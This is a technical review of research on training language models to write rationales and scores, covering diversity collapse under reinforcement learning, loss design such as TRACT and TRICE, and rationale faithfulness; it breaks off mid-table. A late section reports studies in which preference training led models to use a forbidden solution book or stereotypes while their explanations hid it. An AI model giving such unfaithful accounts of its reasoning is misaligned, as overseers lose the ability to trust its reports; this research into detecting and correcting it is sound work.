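In reinforcement learning on checkable answers, the model writes several solutions to a problem, a program checks each final answer, and training makes the correct solutions more likely and the incorrect ones less likely. Correct solutions that are already common appear more often in the samples, so they receive more of the reinforcement.

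Suppose a model solves a problem by method A 30% of the time and by method B 10% of the time, both correctly, and goes wrong in the other 60%. Let *p*ᵢ be the probability of outcome *i*, *r*ᵢ its reward of 1 or 0, and *J* the total chance of success, here 0.4. If the model picks an outcome by softmax over logits *z*ᵢ, the direction of the update is

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial z_i} = p_i\,(r_i - J)$$

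This equals 0.18 for method A and 0.06 for method B, although both earn the same reward. After one step of five times these amounts, the probabilities are 70% for A, 13% for B and 17% for errors. The model is much more accurate, but B's share of the correct solutions has fallen from 25% to 15%.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, measured the effect of continuing this process for too long. They trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model on about 7,500 problems, with 20 passes through the set and eight attempts per problem. Between the fifth and twentieth passes, the chance that a single attempt was correct on two difficult tests rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while the chance that at least one of 256 attempts was correct fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

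They attribute the fall to most updates being on problems that the model could already solve in some attempts. If the chance of success per attempt is *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. A problem that the model solves in one attempt out of eight has an estimated *p* of 12.5%, which already makes at least one success in 256 attempts almost certain. Further training on that problem can hardly raise this chance, but it still concentrates probability on the solutions the model favours. By the end, problems that the model solved in at least seven of eight attempts made up 64.3% of training, up from 16.0%.

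After training, the model solved some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, but it failed a larger number that the base model had solved. When the researchers updated the model only on problems with no success in eight attempts, its success rate within 256 attempts on difficult tests rose above the base model's. Stopping training after five passes also preserved much of the variety.

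These losses matter more to someone who can check 256 answers and keep the right one than to someone who averages ratings. An answer that a model gives once in 256 runs has almost no chance of winning a vote, and it changes the mean by less than 0.02 on a 1-to-5 scale.

Results on confidence are more relevant to numerical predictions. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) tracked the entropy of a model's token probabilities in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*. As entropy fell during training, responses became less varied. The model also gave higher probabilities to both correct and incorrect responses, and the gap between them narrowed, so its confidence became a poorer guide to whether it was right.

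Jin and colleagues prevented the collapse in entropy by adding a bonus that switched on whenever entropy fell below its original level. Accuracy on a mathematics competition kept rising and ended higher than without the bonus. They traced most of the collapse to the tokens that training reinforces, and giving those tokens less weight also kept entropy up.

Rewarding a model for matching one person's label creates a further problem in rating tasks, because it favours removing minority answers completely. Suppose 60% of people would give an essay a 4 and 40% would give it a 3. A model that always answers 4 earns the reward 60% of the time, while one that answers 4 and 3 in the same proportions as people earns it 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²).

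### When narrowing only removes errors

Lower entropy may simply mean that a model makes fewer mistakes. Yu, Li and Wu (2026) make this argument in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, and separate the two possibilities with an exact formula. If *R* records whether a solution *Y* is correct and *p* is the chance that it is, the total entropy is

$$H(Y) = H(R) + p\,H(Y \mid \text{correct}) + (1-p)\,H(Y \mid \text{wrong})$$

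In the example with two methods, suppose the errors are spread evenly over six wrong answers. The update reduces total entropy by 0.85, from 1.97 to 1.12, and the last term accounts for 0.77 of that, so most of the lost variety is mistakes. But the entropy among correct solutions also falls, from 0.56 to 0.43, and you can't see this from the total alone.

Yu and colleagues trained models with 3 and 7 billion parameters using six versions of reinforcement learning. They grouped correct solutions by mathematical strategy and calculated an effective number of strategies, which gives rare ones less weight. After training, the models kept 83.7% to 99.9% of their original number. One training method drove token entropy almost to zero, but this greatly overstated the loss of useful variety, since the larger model still answered 71% of a set of mathematics problems correctly and kept 85.9% of its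 strategies.

They trained each model once, for a single pass through 8,000 problems, so the results don't contradict the losses that Chen, Zheng and colleagues found after 20 passes. Methods that kept more strategies also tended to solve more problems within 64 attempts, though this comparison covers only five or six methods at each model size.

Karouzos and colleagues divided Olmo 3's loss of variety in a similar way. On one set of programming problems, less than 10% of the loss remained when they compared only correct answers, so almost all of the lost variety had been errors. The share remaining was 57% to 64% for mathematics and 83% for following formatting instructions. Think's answers varied so little that voting over 16 samples improved its accuracy on GSM8K by only 0.4 points, compared with 24 points for the base model. On questions designed to catch common misconceptions, voting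 made every model less accurate.

This defence of narrowing depends on knowing which answers are wrong. When people disagree about an essay, a 2 from a strict marker is not a mistake that training should remove. The formula can't separate harmless from harmful narrowing until someone decides which ratings count as valid.

### Getting a distribution without repeated sampling

Even if repeated runs give nearly the same answer, a single rationale may contain reasons for other answers. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) extracted such reasons in *Threading the Needle*. A reasoning model wrote one long rationale for a multiple-choice question, and another model sorted the rationale's statements into reasons for and against each option. Software replaced each extracted statement with the closest matching passage in the rationale to prevent invented reasons. An LLM judge then read the reasons and ranked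 or scored the options.

The table shows the results with a small Qwen model as the judge. The rank correlations compare its ranking of the options with people's, and the distance is the square root of the Jensen-Shannon divergence from people's label distribution:

| Text given to the judge | Sentence pairs, rank correlation | Sentence pairs, distance | Social IQA, rank correlation | CommonsenseQA, rank correlation |
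|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.512 | 0.264 | 0.607 | 0.628 |
| Supporting reasons from DeepSeek-R1 | 0.641 | 0.255 | 0.695 | 0.679 |
| Explanations written by people | 0.787 | 0.246 | 0.438 | 0.523 |

The extracted reasons improved the ranking on all three sets but reduced the distance by only about 3%. When Chen, Hu and colleagues swapped rationales between models, the text likewise influenced the top answer more than it influenced the rest of the distribution. Reasons against an option made the results worse when the judge read them alone, perhaps because they were vaguer than the reasons in favor. The human explanations for the last two sets didn't help, perhaps because they were few and often vague.

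Chen, Liu and colleagues prefer rankings partly because exact shares vary between groups of annotators. On 15 sentence pairs that appear in four datasets, the shares were identical in 2.2% of comparisons and the rankings in 43.3%. But groups of four, five and 100 people could seldom produce identical shares even if they held the same views. A ranking also omits the size of the difference between shares, which may be what a user most needs, since 51% against 49% gives the same order as 99% against 1%.

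Another approach is to ask the model for several answers at once, each with its probability. *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) credits this method, called verbalized sampling, to a 2025 paper by Zhang and colleagues. The version in *Gacha Decoding* (2026) tells the model to sample its responses from "the full distribution" and to estimate the probability of each. *Gacha Decoding* also describes sampling a short plan at a high temperature and then writing a full response from it, so that the variety comes from the plans. For essay marking, one plan might be to judge mainly by argument, and another to judge mainly by style.

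It isn't clear that asking for probabilities helps. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) used simple questions with many answers to compare verbalized sampling with a plain request for all the answers. With up to 50 answers from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the plain request covered 88.6% of the possible answers, and the original verbalized-sampling prompt covered 79.2%. *Not All Layers Need Tuning* got more variety by combining verbalized sampling with restoring some of the network's layers to their state before post-training. This fits the finding that much of the narrowing is in the weights.

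Both comparisons counted how many different answers were given. This is the wrong test for a rating, because any model can list the scores from 1 to 5, and assigning each score the right probability is harder. The study by Ni and colleagues is better evidence that a model can do this by stating a distribution, though with large errors.

### How a rationale can narrow answers and still match people better

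The judges that Wang, Zhang and Choi tested gave narrower score distributions after an explanation, while Ni and colleagues found that rationales brought conversational models closer to human disagreement. These studies measured different quantities:

| Study | What the researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wang, Zhang and Choi | Spread of the score probabilities after one explanation | Narrower than without an explanation |
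| Ni and colleagues | Share of annotators that the model states | Usually closer to the true share with a rationale, in conversational models |
| Chen, Hu and colleagues | Scores for the answer options, converted in a way that evens them out | Usually closer to the human distribution after a rationale |
| Kamath and colleagues | Spread of 30 stated likelihoods for one item | Narrower than people's |
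| Karouzos and colleagues | Differences in meaning between 16 final answers | About the same with and without a rationale |

One model could produce all of these results. Suppose 60% of people call a post hateful. After a rationale, the model might give "yes" a probability of 99% when it has to choose a label, which is 39 points from the human share. If asked instead what share of people would say yes, the model might write "65%" in every run. That estimate would be only 5 points off, even though it never varied. The two numbers differ because the 99% is the model's probability of choosing a label, while the 65% is its estimate of how people would answer.

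Even when two studies use the same kind of readout, a narrower distribution can be closer to people's or further away, depending on the item. If a model gives "yes" a probability of 60% before a rationale and 95% after it, the gap between the model and people shrinks from 30 points to 5 on a post that 90% of people call hateful. On a post that divides people evenly, the gap grows from 10 points to 45. An average over items on which people mostly agree can therefore improve while predictions for disputed items get worse.

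## Training experiments on the loss: text prediction against numerical accuracy

A model that gives overconfident or poorly ranked predictions after a rationale may have learned to do so in training. Developers often teach a model to write a rationale and a score by having it predict example texts one token at a time, with the score as the last token. The loss, which is the quantity that training reduces, then differs from a measure of the score's accuracy in two ways. Nearly all the tokens it covers belong to the rationale, and it penalizes a score that is wrong by one point as much as a score that is wrong by four. Researchers have tried to correct both of these objective mismatches by changing the loss.

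### Cross-entropy on a rationale and a score

The usual loss is cross-entropy. For an essay *x*, a rationale with tokens *r*₁, *r*₂ and so on up to *r*_T, and a score *s*, it is

$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(r_t \mid x, r_{<t}) \;-\; \log p(s \mid x, r)$$

Each term in the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token in the example. A token with a probability of 98% adds 0.02 to the loss, and one with 20% adds 1.61. Training adjusts the network's weights in a direction set by the gradient, which measures how the loss changes with each weight.

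This formula rewards matching the exact wording of the example. If the example contains the comment "the thesis is clear" but the model gave a higher probability to "the main argument is easy to follow", the loss rises, although both comments support the same score. *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference* suggests that cross-entropy may therefore favour style over substance, since specifying the wording of an argument takes far more information than specifying the argument itself.

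The last term also depends on the rationale in the training example, not on one the model wrote. If GPT-4 wrote the examples, the model learns to score an essay given GPT-4's comments, but in use it has to score the essay given its own.

### One score token among many

*DICE* (Li, Liao and colleagues, 2025) trained small models to analyse a larger model's answer and then restate it in a required format. On a set of mathematics problems, the training examples had about 25 formatting tokens and 135 rationale tokens for every answer token, so the answer made up 0.6% of the text. Li and colleagues argue that this imbalance can let the rationale dominate the gradient and leave the model with too little training on the answer.

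But a token's effect on the gradient also depends on how well the model already predicts it. If the model gives the correct token a probability of *p*, the derivative of the loss with respect to that token's logit is −(1 − *p*), so each token the model already predicts well contributes little. Suppose the model gives each of the 135 rationale tokens a probability of 98% and the answer a probability of 20%. The answer then makes up less than 1% of these tokens but accounts for 37% of their loss.

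The effect on the weights also depends on whether the tokens push in the same direction. In this example, each rationale token has an error of 0.02 and the answer has an error of 0.8. If all the rationale tokens pushed the weights the same way, their errors would add up to 2.7, more than three times the answer's. If they pushed in unrelated directions, their combined size would be only about 0.02 × √135, or 0.23. (This treats an error of a given size as having the same effect on the weights whichever token it comes from.)

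Li and colleagues had the small model write its own training rationales, which they note contain little that is new to it. That would tend to make the rationale's gradient smaller, which weakens their argument. In other cases, the text does account for most of the loss. *TRACT* measured how well an untrained Mistral model predicted GPT-4's rationales, and the result corresponds to an average loss of 2.05 per token. Guessing at random among five scores gives a loss of only 1.61, so the text would account for almost all of the loss at the start of training.

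### Giving the answer more weight

Several teams have directly changed how much each part of the text counts in the loss. In *Balanced Thinking*, Perek, Wiesel and colleagues (2026) trained vision-language models on examples from a dataset whose rationales were on average 150 times as long as its answers. They averaged the loss separately over the rationale and the answer before adding the two, which raised the answer's relative weight about 150-fold. For Qwen2.5-VL-3B, accuracy rose only from 85.0% to 85.2% on science questions and from 71.4% to 71.6% on questions about diagrams. When they also gradually halved the rationale's weight during training, accuracy reached 85.5% and 71.9%.

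Another model, LLaVA, had the largest gain on the science questions, with accuracy rising from 80.2% to 82.6%. But Perek and colleagues had counted the marker that ends the rationale as part of the answer, and the share of LLaVA's outputs that never reached an answer fell from 4.8% to 2.8%. Among outputs with an answer, accuracy rose only from about 84.2% to 85.0%, so most of the gain came from teaching the model to stop reasoning and answer.

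Reweighting had a much larger effect for Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails*, who trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to judge whether a user's request is safe. They averaged the loss separately within the reasoning, the safety label, the explanation and the formatting. These are the results when the training and test requests came from the same collection, on a score out of 100 that combines missed cases and false alarms:

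| Collection | No rationale, ordinary loss | Short rationale, ordinary loss | Short rationale, separate averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS2.0 | 83.9 | 83.6 | 86.8 |
| WildGuardMix | 88.0 | 87.4 | 89.2 |
| ToxicChat | 81.3 | 52.6 | 83.3 |

Counting tests on the other collections, the experiments covered nine combinations of training and test data. With the ordinary loss, adding a short rationale lowered the score for the safety label in all nine. With the separate averages, the model with a rationale scored higher than the one without in seven.

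This does not show that the rationale helped in those seven cases. The version without a rationale kept the ordinary loss, in which formatting tokens can still outnumber the label, and it might have improved too if Islam and colleagues had reweighted its loss. Their new loss also has terms that encourage the reasoning to agree with the label. In a version that argued both sides before deciding, removing any one of these terms changed the label score by less than four points, so the separate averages are probably the main reason for the larger gains.

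Shi, Kou and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Supervised Fine-Tuning*, went further and removed the rationale from the loss altogether. The rationale stayed in the model's input, but only the answer tokens affected the weights. They did this either from the start or as a second stage after ordinary training. The table gives average accuracy on four sets of questions, with the share of outputs in the required format in brackets:

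| Model | Loss on all tokens | Loss on the answer only | All tokens, then the answer only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 73.0% (97%) | 70.9% (75%) | 77.9% (>99%) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 67.0% (96%) | 71.8% (0%) | 73.7% (96%) |
| SmolLM3-3B | 55.7% (96%) | 62.8% (7%) | 61.1% (91%) |

Two of the three models answered more accurately when they had not been trained to write the rationale, but they almost never used the required format. The second stage mostly avoided this problem but required more training. For Qwen3-8B, essentially all of the gain came from one set of mathematics problems, where accuracy rose from 61% to 81%. On the other three sets, accuracy changed by less than one percentage point.

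### Near misses and distant errors

Reweighting leaves the other mismatch in place, because cross-entropy depends only on the probability of the correct token. Suppose an essay's true score is 1 and the model gives that score a probability of 40%. The loss is the same wherever the remaining 60% goes, but the mean prediction is not:

| Remaining 60% | Cross-entropy | Mean prediction | Squared error |
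|---|---|---|---|
| On a score of 2 | 0.916 | 1.6 | 0.36 |
| On a score of 5 | 0.916 | 3.4 | 5.76 |

With unlimited data, a sufficiently flexible model trained with cross-entropy could predict scores as accurately as one trained with squared error. Cross-entropy is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often each score occurs, and the mean score under those probabilities is also the best prediction for squared error. But a real model makes some errors, and cross-entropy does not penalize numerically large errors more than small ones.

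Regression-aware inference, which Lukasik and colleagues proposed, changes only how we read the prediction, by reporting the mean. Regression-aware training puts that mean into the loss. For a true score *y**, these are

$$\hat y = \sum_{k=1}^{5} k\, p_k \qquad\qquad L = (\hat y - y^*)^2$$

We can see the difference in what the model learns by comparing the gradients. If the probabilities come from a softmax over five logits *z*ₖ, raising one logit changes the mean by *p*ₖ(*k* − *ŷ*). By the chain rule,

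$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k} = 2\,(\hat y - y^*)\, p_k\,(k - \hat y)$$

In the example, this gives a gradient of 0.29 on the wrong score's logit when that score is 2 and 4.61 when it is 5, so training pushes the logit down 16 times as hard for the more distant score. Under cross-entropy, the gradient is 0.6 in both cases.

Squared error on the mean also has a weakness, because it does not depend on the spread of the model's predictions. A model that puts all its probability on 3 has the same loss as one that splits it equally between 1 and 5. If people disagree about an essay, this loss alone does not train the model to represent their disagreement.

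### Adding squared error to rationale training

*TRACT* combines the two kinds of loss. It uses cross-entropy on the rationale and the score token, and adds the squared error of the mean score predicted after the rationale. The training set has about 100,000 answers to assess, each with a rationale and a score from 1 to 5. GPT-4 produced all of it, including the scores treated as correct.

Training has two stages. In the first, the model learns from GPT-4's rationales and scores. It then writes a new rationale and score for every training item, and the researchers replace its score with the original one. In the second stage, they start again from the untrained model and train it on these pairs, so the rationales it learns from resemble those it will write in use. Some of these rationales support the wrong score, so the model can also learn how much to rely on them.

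The researchers tested a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on four sets of assessments. These are the average Pearson correlations with the correct scores, using one rationale per item:

| Training loss | Rationales in training | Prediction | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | None | One score | 0.488 |
| Cross-entropy | GPT-4's | One score | 0.557 |
| Squared error | None | Mean | 0.623 |
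| Both | GPT-4's | Mean | 0.556 |
| Cross-entropy | The model's own | One score | 0.521 |
| Cross-entropy | The model's own | Mean | 0.617 |
| Both (TRACT) | The model's own | Mean | 0.650 |

TRACT did best, but most of its advantage over ordinary training did not come from the rationale. With the model's own rationales, reading the mean instead of a single score raised the correlation by 0.096, and adding squared error to the training raised it by another 0.033. The most direct test of the rationale compares TRACT with squared-error training without a rationale, and TRACT's correlation was 0.027 higher.

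That gain was also uneven across test sets. On the set most like the training data, the correlation was almost the same with a rationale (0.931) as without one (0.932). The largest difference was on MT-Bench (0.555 with a rationale and 0.483 without). MT-Bench has only 320 items here, so a correlation near 0.5 has a standard error of roughly 0.04. With a Llama model, the average gain was again about 0.03, but most of it came from a different set of 320 items.

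Training the model on GPT-4's rationales instead of its own made its predictions worse by 0.094, leaving them less accurate than those of a model trained with squared error and no rationales. When GPT-4 rated the quality of 200 rationales from each source, its own averaged 4.78 out of 5 and the model's averaged 4.50. Despite their lower ratings, the model's own rationales were better for training because they resembled what it would later write.

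The two losses also had to be used at the same time. When the researchers trained with cross-entropy first and then with squared error alone, the model often failed to finish its rationales properly. In one output, it wrote that an answer adapted well to the user's language, added a 5 in brackets, and then gave an overall score of 2. Squared error on the score doesn't penalize text that is incoherent or inconsistent with the number.

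### Whether the trained score depends on the rationale

TRACT's squared-error term trains the model to predict an accurate score from a given rationale. It does not directly reward the model for writing a more useful rationale, because the rationale is fixed before the score is computed. The model still learns to write rationales by imitation.

The researchers also had the model from the first stage score the training items after GPT-4's rationales and after its own. Its typical error was 0.12 points with GPT-4's rationales and 0.63 with its own. The model and the items were the same in both cases, so the rationale must have affected the score. GPT-4 had supplied both the training rationales and their scores, and the model had probably learned either to infer the score from the text or to recall it from a rationale it had already seen.

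After the second stage, the typical error was 0.45 whether the model read its training rationales or new ones it had generated. The gap between training and use was gone, but we can't tell from this how strongly the final model relies on its rationale. The errors would be equal if both sets of rationales were equally informative, and also if the model had learned to ignore them.

When the researchers averaged TRACT's predictions over more rationales, its correlation stayed about the same. The model trained with cross-entropy improved with more rationales but never matched TRACT's result with one. Some improvement was expected because averaging sampled scores reduces the variance within each rationale, which TRACT avoids by using the mean score. TRACT's flat result suggests that its mean score varied little between rationales. The rationales may have had little influence, or they may all have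 led to similar scores. Prometheus-2-7B, a judge trained on additional data, also improved with averaging, and TRACT clearly outperformed it only when there were few rationales.

A higher correlation after joint training therefore doesn't show that the rationale caused the improvement. The same weights produce the text and the score, so learning to comment on evidence may improve how the network represents it, which could improve the score even if the comments had no effect on it. Do and colleagues trained a small model to write its score before its reason, and it improved in this way. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to withhold a single trained model's rationales or swap them between similar items.

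### Training rationales to make the right answer likely

Another approach drops the example rationale and rewards any text that leads to the right answer. The loss is the negative logarithm of the right answer's marginal probability, which is its average probability over the rationales the model might write. In the earlier example with 70% positive rationales, the marginal probability of a 4 was 0.45, so if 4 is correct, the loss is 0.80.

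The gradient of this loss weights each rationale by its probability given the correct answer:

$$p(z \mid x, y) = \frac{p(z \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, z)}{p(y \mid x)}$$

The positive rationales led to a 4 with probability 0.6, so they make up 0.7 × 0.6/0.45, or 93%, of the rationales that led to a 4. Training would raise their share of all rationales above 70% without checking whether their comments on the essay are true.

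*Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference* introduced TRICE, an early method of this kind, in 2023. TRICE keeps one rationale in memory for each question. At each step the model writes a new rationale, which replaces the old one if it leads to the correct answer. The model then trains on the rationale in memory. The full version also makes incorrect attempts less likely.

The researchers used a version of Google's PaLM 2 and trained only a set of vectors placed before the question. On GSM8K, the model answered 19.4% of problems correctly after training without rationales, 58.6% after imitating rationales written by people, and 77.7% with TRICE. The gap was much smaller on 27 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, where accuracy was 70.4% after training without rationales and 72.8% with TRICE, or 76.7% if TRICE started from a few human examples. Voting over 40 rationales added about nine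 points to TRICE's result on GSM8K but less than one point to either of its results on BIG-Bench Hard.

The derivation assumes that the rationale completely determines the answer, on the grounds that a good rationale leaves no ambiguity. This is reasonable for arithmetic but not for comments on an essay, although the method also extends to looser relationships between rationale and answer. Even on tasks where the assumption is reasonable, the researchers found some correct answers with faulty reasoning.

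They had also tried an alternative in which a second model saw the correct answer and wrote rationales for training. In some runs the rationales shrank to nothing. In others, the second model wrote much the same text as it would have without the answer, including its mistakes, then added the correct answer at the end. This happened partly because the approximation tended to favour short texts, but it shows that a model can make the right answer likely without a rationale that supports it.

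Zhou, Liu and colleagues returned to this approach in their work on variational reasoning. They also use a second model, *q*, which writes rationales after seeing a hint *y′* about the correct answer. Instead of the marginal probability, which is too costly to compute, they maximise a lower bound on its logarithm:

$$\log p(y \mid x) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\log p(y \mid x, z)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z \mid x, y') \,\|\, p(z \mid x)\big)$$

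The first term on the right is higher when the rationales make the correct answer likely. The second term subtracts a penalty when the rationales differ from what the main model would write without the hint. This penalty discourages *q* from stating the answer in the rationale. Zhou and colleagues still found that shortcut to be a risk and changed how they trained *q* to avoid it.

After training on about 17,000 mathematics and programming problems, a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters averaged 55.7% accuracy on five mathematics tests, compared with 51.4% after training to imitate the rationales in the same data. When *q* had no hint, average accuracy was 48.2%.

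Zhou and colleagues also point out that reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers differs in maximising the probability of success *P* rather than its logarithm. The gradient of *P* is *P* times the gradient of log *P*. Relative to training on the logarithm, a question that the model answers correctly 80% of the time therefore gets eight times the weight of one that it answers correctly 10% of the time, so the model learns less from the questions it finds hardest.

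Training on the marginal probability does not require the rationale to match any particular wording, but it is no better than cross-entropy at distinguishing near misses from larger errors. If the correct score is 4, a rationale that leads to a 3 gets no more reward than one that leads to a 1.

### Rewarding closeness to human choices

*Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) used a reward that addresses both mismatches. The model wrote a rationale, then predicted the percentage of people who would choose each of two options, such as $27 for certain or a gamble with a 90% chance of $25 and a 10% chance of $92. The main reward was one minus the absolute difference between the predicted and actual shares. For example, if the model predicted that 60% of people would choose the second option and 71% did, the reward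 was 0.89. The wording of the rationale did not affect this reward.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 13,102 problems and tested it on 1,462 others. For comparison, they trained the same model to write the percentages directly, with cross-entropy on either all the text or only the human data:

| Training | Rationale | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy on all the text | No | 0.0144 |
| Cross-entropy on the human data only | No | 0.0155 |
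| Reinforcement learning | Yes | 0.0148 |

None of the differences was statistically significant, and all three errors correspond to a typical miss of about 12 percentage points. The model trained by reinforcement learning needed far more computation, because it wrote 12 outputs for each training problem, and their length settled at 500 to 650 tokens. An earlier neural network that received the amounts and probabilities as numbers had a lower error, 0.0113.

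Here the rationale neither improved the prediction nor made it noticeably worse. Zhu, Xie and colleagues value it as a possible explanation of how people choose. After training, the rationales referred more often to psychological factors and biases. When they replaced the human choices with those of an agent that always maximised expected value, the rationales changed to match that agent's behaviour.

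This shows that the text responded to the training data, but the same would happen if the model had learned separately to predict a choice and to describe it. The model also earned a small bonus for placing its answer after some reasoning, so the rationales could have persisted even if they didn't help prediction.

### Tasks on which rationale training lowers accuracy

Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets*, compared training with and without rationales on 18 tasks. For each task, they had GPT-3.5 write rationales for 20,000 examples and kept only the rationales that reached the correct answer. They trained one copy of LLaMA-2-7B on the answers with rationales and another on the answers alone. At test time, they took a vote over ten samples.

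Even with the vote, rationales lowered accuracy on 11 of the 18 tasks. They raised it by more than 40 points on all four sets of mathematics problems, and also raised it on two sets of science questions. They did not lower it on one other task. The 11 tasks where accuracy fell involved judgements such as the sentiment of a review, whether two sentences mean the same thing, or which sense of a word the writer intended. Marking an essay is more like these tasks than like arithmetic.

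The direction of the effect stayed the same when the team changed the learning rate, the number of passes through the data or the instructions for writing rationales. Rationales still lowered accuracy on some tasks when the team used other models of similar age, and when Llama-3.1-70B or GPT-4o-mini wrote the rationales.

Zhu, Xu and colleagues attribute the differences to task difficulty. Rationales helped more on tasks where the model trained on answers alone was less accurate, and their fitted line implies a gain only when that accuracy is below about 84%. (The formula as printed lacks a minus sign.) But some of this relationship would appear by chance, because they calculate the gain by subtracting the accuracy of the model trained on answers alone. If that model happened to do badly on a task, the task will look both harder and more improved by rationales.

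Rationales reduced calibration error on 12 of the 18 tasks. On the five tasks where calibration improved most, the average error was 0.059 with rationales and 0.506 without. Zhu, Xu and colleagues measured confidence as the share of the ten samples that agreed, so a model that gave the same wrong answer ten times counted as fully confident.

This also helps to explain why the gains in calibration followed the gains in accuracy so closely, with a correlation of 0.97. If a model gives the same answer all ten times it is asked each question, its calibration error is the share of questions it gets wrong. Any increase in accuracy then reduces the calibration error by the same amount, even if the model is no better at distinguishing its doubtful answers from the rest.

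## Training experiments and audits on rationales rewarded for looking good

Developers also train language models on preferences. A person, or a reward model trained to imitate people's preferences, rates whole responses, and training makes the highly rated ones more likely. If a response contains an essay score and a rationale, the rating can depend on whether the score seems right and whether the rationale is convincing. It can't depend on how the model actually produced the score, so a convincing but unfaithful rationale can be rated as highly as a faithful one, or higher.

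### Hiding a forbidden cue

Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025), in *Truthful or Fabricated?*, built two tasks in which an honest explanation could lower the reward. In one, Llama-3.1-8B answered algebra questions. The prompt included a "math book" with the solution to each question, but the model was told not to use it. In the other, the model chose "his" or "her" for a sentence about someone such as a toolmaker, and was told not to rely on stereotypes about professions.

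To test whether the model used these cues, researchers replaced the solution with an unrelated one and the profession with a neutral word such as "person". Even before preference training, accuracy was 18.1 points higher with the right solution in the prompt than with the unrelated one, but the share of explanations that mentioned using the book differed by only 1.6 points.

The reward models gave correct answers high scores, but lower ones if the explanation mentioned using the book. A model could therefore score highest by using the book without mentioning it. When the team sampled 16 responses and kept the one that the larger reward model scored highest, accuracy rose from 75.2% to 93.6%, while mentions of using the book fell from 2.7% to 1.7%. But accuracy without the solution rose at least as much, from about 56% to 79%, so the gain doesn't show that the chosen responses relied more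 on the book.

The pronoun task gives clearer evidence. Stereotypical choices rose from 56.7% to 72.4% when the prompt named the profession, but only from about 49% to 52% when it did not. Admissions of bias rose too, but by less, from 23.3% to 30.3%.

Ferreira and colleagues then trained the model on pairs of high-scoring and low-scoring responses, and tried to correct the reward with causal information. Before the reward model scored a response, they checked whether removing the cue changed the model's answer. If it did, they added a sentence to the response stating that the model had used the cue. In a stricter version, they added the sentence only if the original answer matched the cue and the new one did not.

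The table shows the share of explanations they counted as unfaithful after training with the larger reward model. These explanations did not mention the cue, although the answer matched it only when it was present:

| Reward used in training | Algebra, single answer | Algebra, majority of 16 | Pronouns, single answer | Pronouns, majority of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 24.8% | 27.2% | 13.7% | 14.1% |
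| Ordinary reward | 27.2% | 33.9% | 20.8% | 25.0% |
| Admission added if the answer changed | 28.3% | 35.2% | 10.7% | 7.5% |
| Admission added under the stricter rule | 23.6% | 32.5% | 12.3% | 11.7% |

The causal information brought the share of unfaithful explanations on the pronoun task below its level before training, but it helped little in algebra. The algebra test had 254 questions, so the rise from 24.8% to 27.2% amounts to about six questions. With a smaller reward model, ordinary preference training did not increase unfaithful explanations on the pronoun task.

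The added sentence lowers the reward for using a cue whether or not the explanation mentions it, so the model gains nothing by hiding the cue but isn't rewarded for disclosing it either. Researchers need to know which cue to test and how to remove it. To test whether a model scores essays by their length, for instance, they would have to shorten an essay without making it better or worse.

Training can reward faithfulness directly when an explanation makes a testable claim. In *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025), models learned to explain a classification by listing, removing or editing a single word of the input. The trained models were also more faithful without the one-word limit, though only the listing style improved consistently for every number of words. A claim that one word determined a label is much easier to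 test than a paragraph about an essay's argument.

### Rewarding only the verdict

If the reward depends only on the final verdict, training has no direct reason to preserve good rationales. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, studied this in judges that choose the better of two responses. They measured "rationale consistency", the share of people's reasons that a judge also gives, as follows:

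1. They took pairs of responses for which people had chosen one and explained why. GPT-5 split each explanation into separate, specific reasons and dropped vague ones. They kept the pairs with three to seven reasons.
2. The judge listed five reasons, with the most important first, and then gave its verdict.
3. Another model scored how well each of the judge's reasons matched each human reason, from 0 to 1.
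4. They paired the judge's reasons with the human ones to give the highest total score, using each reason at most once. One broad comment therefore could not match several human reasons.
5. They divided the total by the number of human reasons and averaged the result over all pairs.

In one example, the task was to write advertisements of up to 100 characters for an app called Tips. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both chose the same response as the human expert, who gave four reasons. o3 matched three of them, including that the other response never named the app and broke the character limit, so its consistency was 75%. o3-mini praised the emoji and the label "Under 100 Characters" without checking the length, and scored 0%.

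The best of 19 models averaged only about 40%. The highest possible score is five-sevenths, or about 71%, because five reasons are compared with a list of seven. The measure doesn't directly penalise false reasons, but each one takes up one of the five places.

Wang, Liu and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3 models as judges. When they rewarded only correct verdicts, consistency fell from 25.1% to 21.1% on general tasks and from 23.9% to 16.8% on creative writing. The share of reasons that praised one response without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62%.

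They also trained judges with a reward that multiplied the verdict's score, 1 or 0, by the average precision of the judge's reasons. For each reason that matches a human one, average precision takes the share of the judge's reasons up to that point that match. The sum of these shares is divided by the number of human reasons. If there are four human reasons and the judge's first and third reasons match, the average precision is (1/1 + 2/3)/4, or 0.42. If its fourth and fifth reasons match instead, it is (1/4 + 2/5)/4, or 0.16. The judge therefore gets a higher reward for listing matching reasons first.

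With this reward, consistency rose to 37.2% on general tasks, but only to 25.3% on creative writing, which was not the source of the training data. Verdicts also became more accurate on two separate benchmarks:

| Judge | Reward | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | Verdict only | 83.6% | 70.0% |
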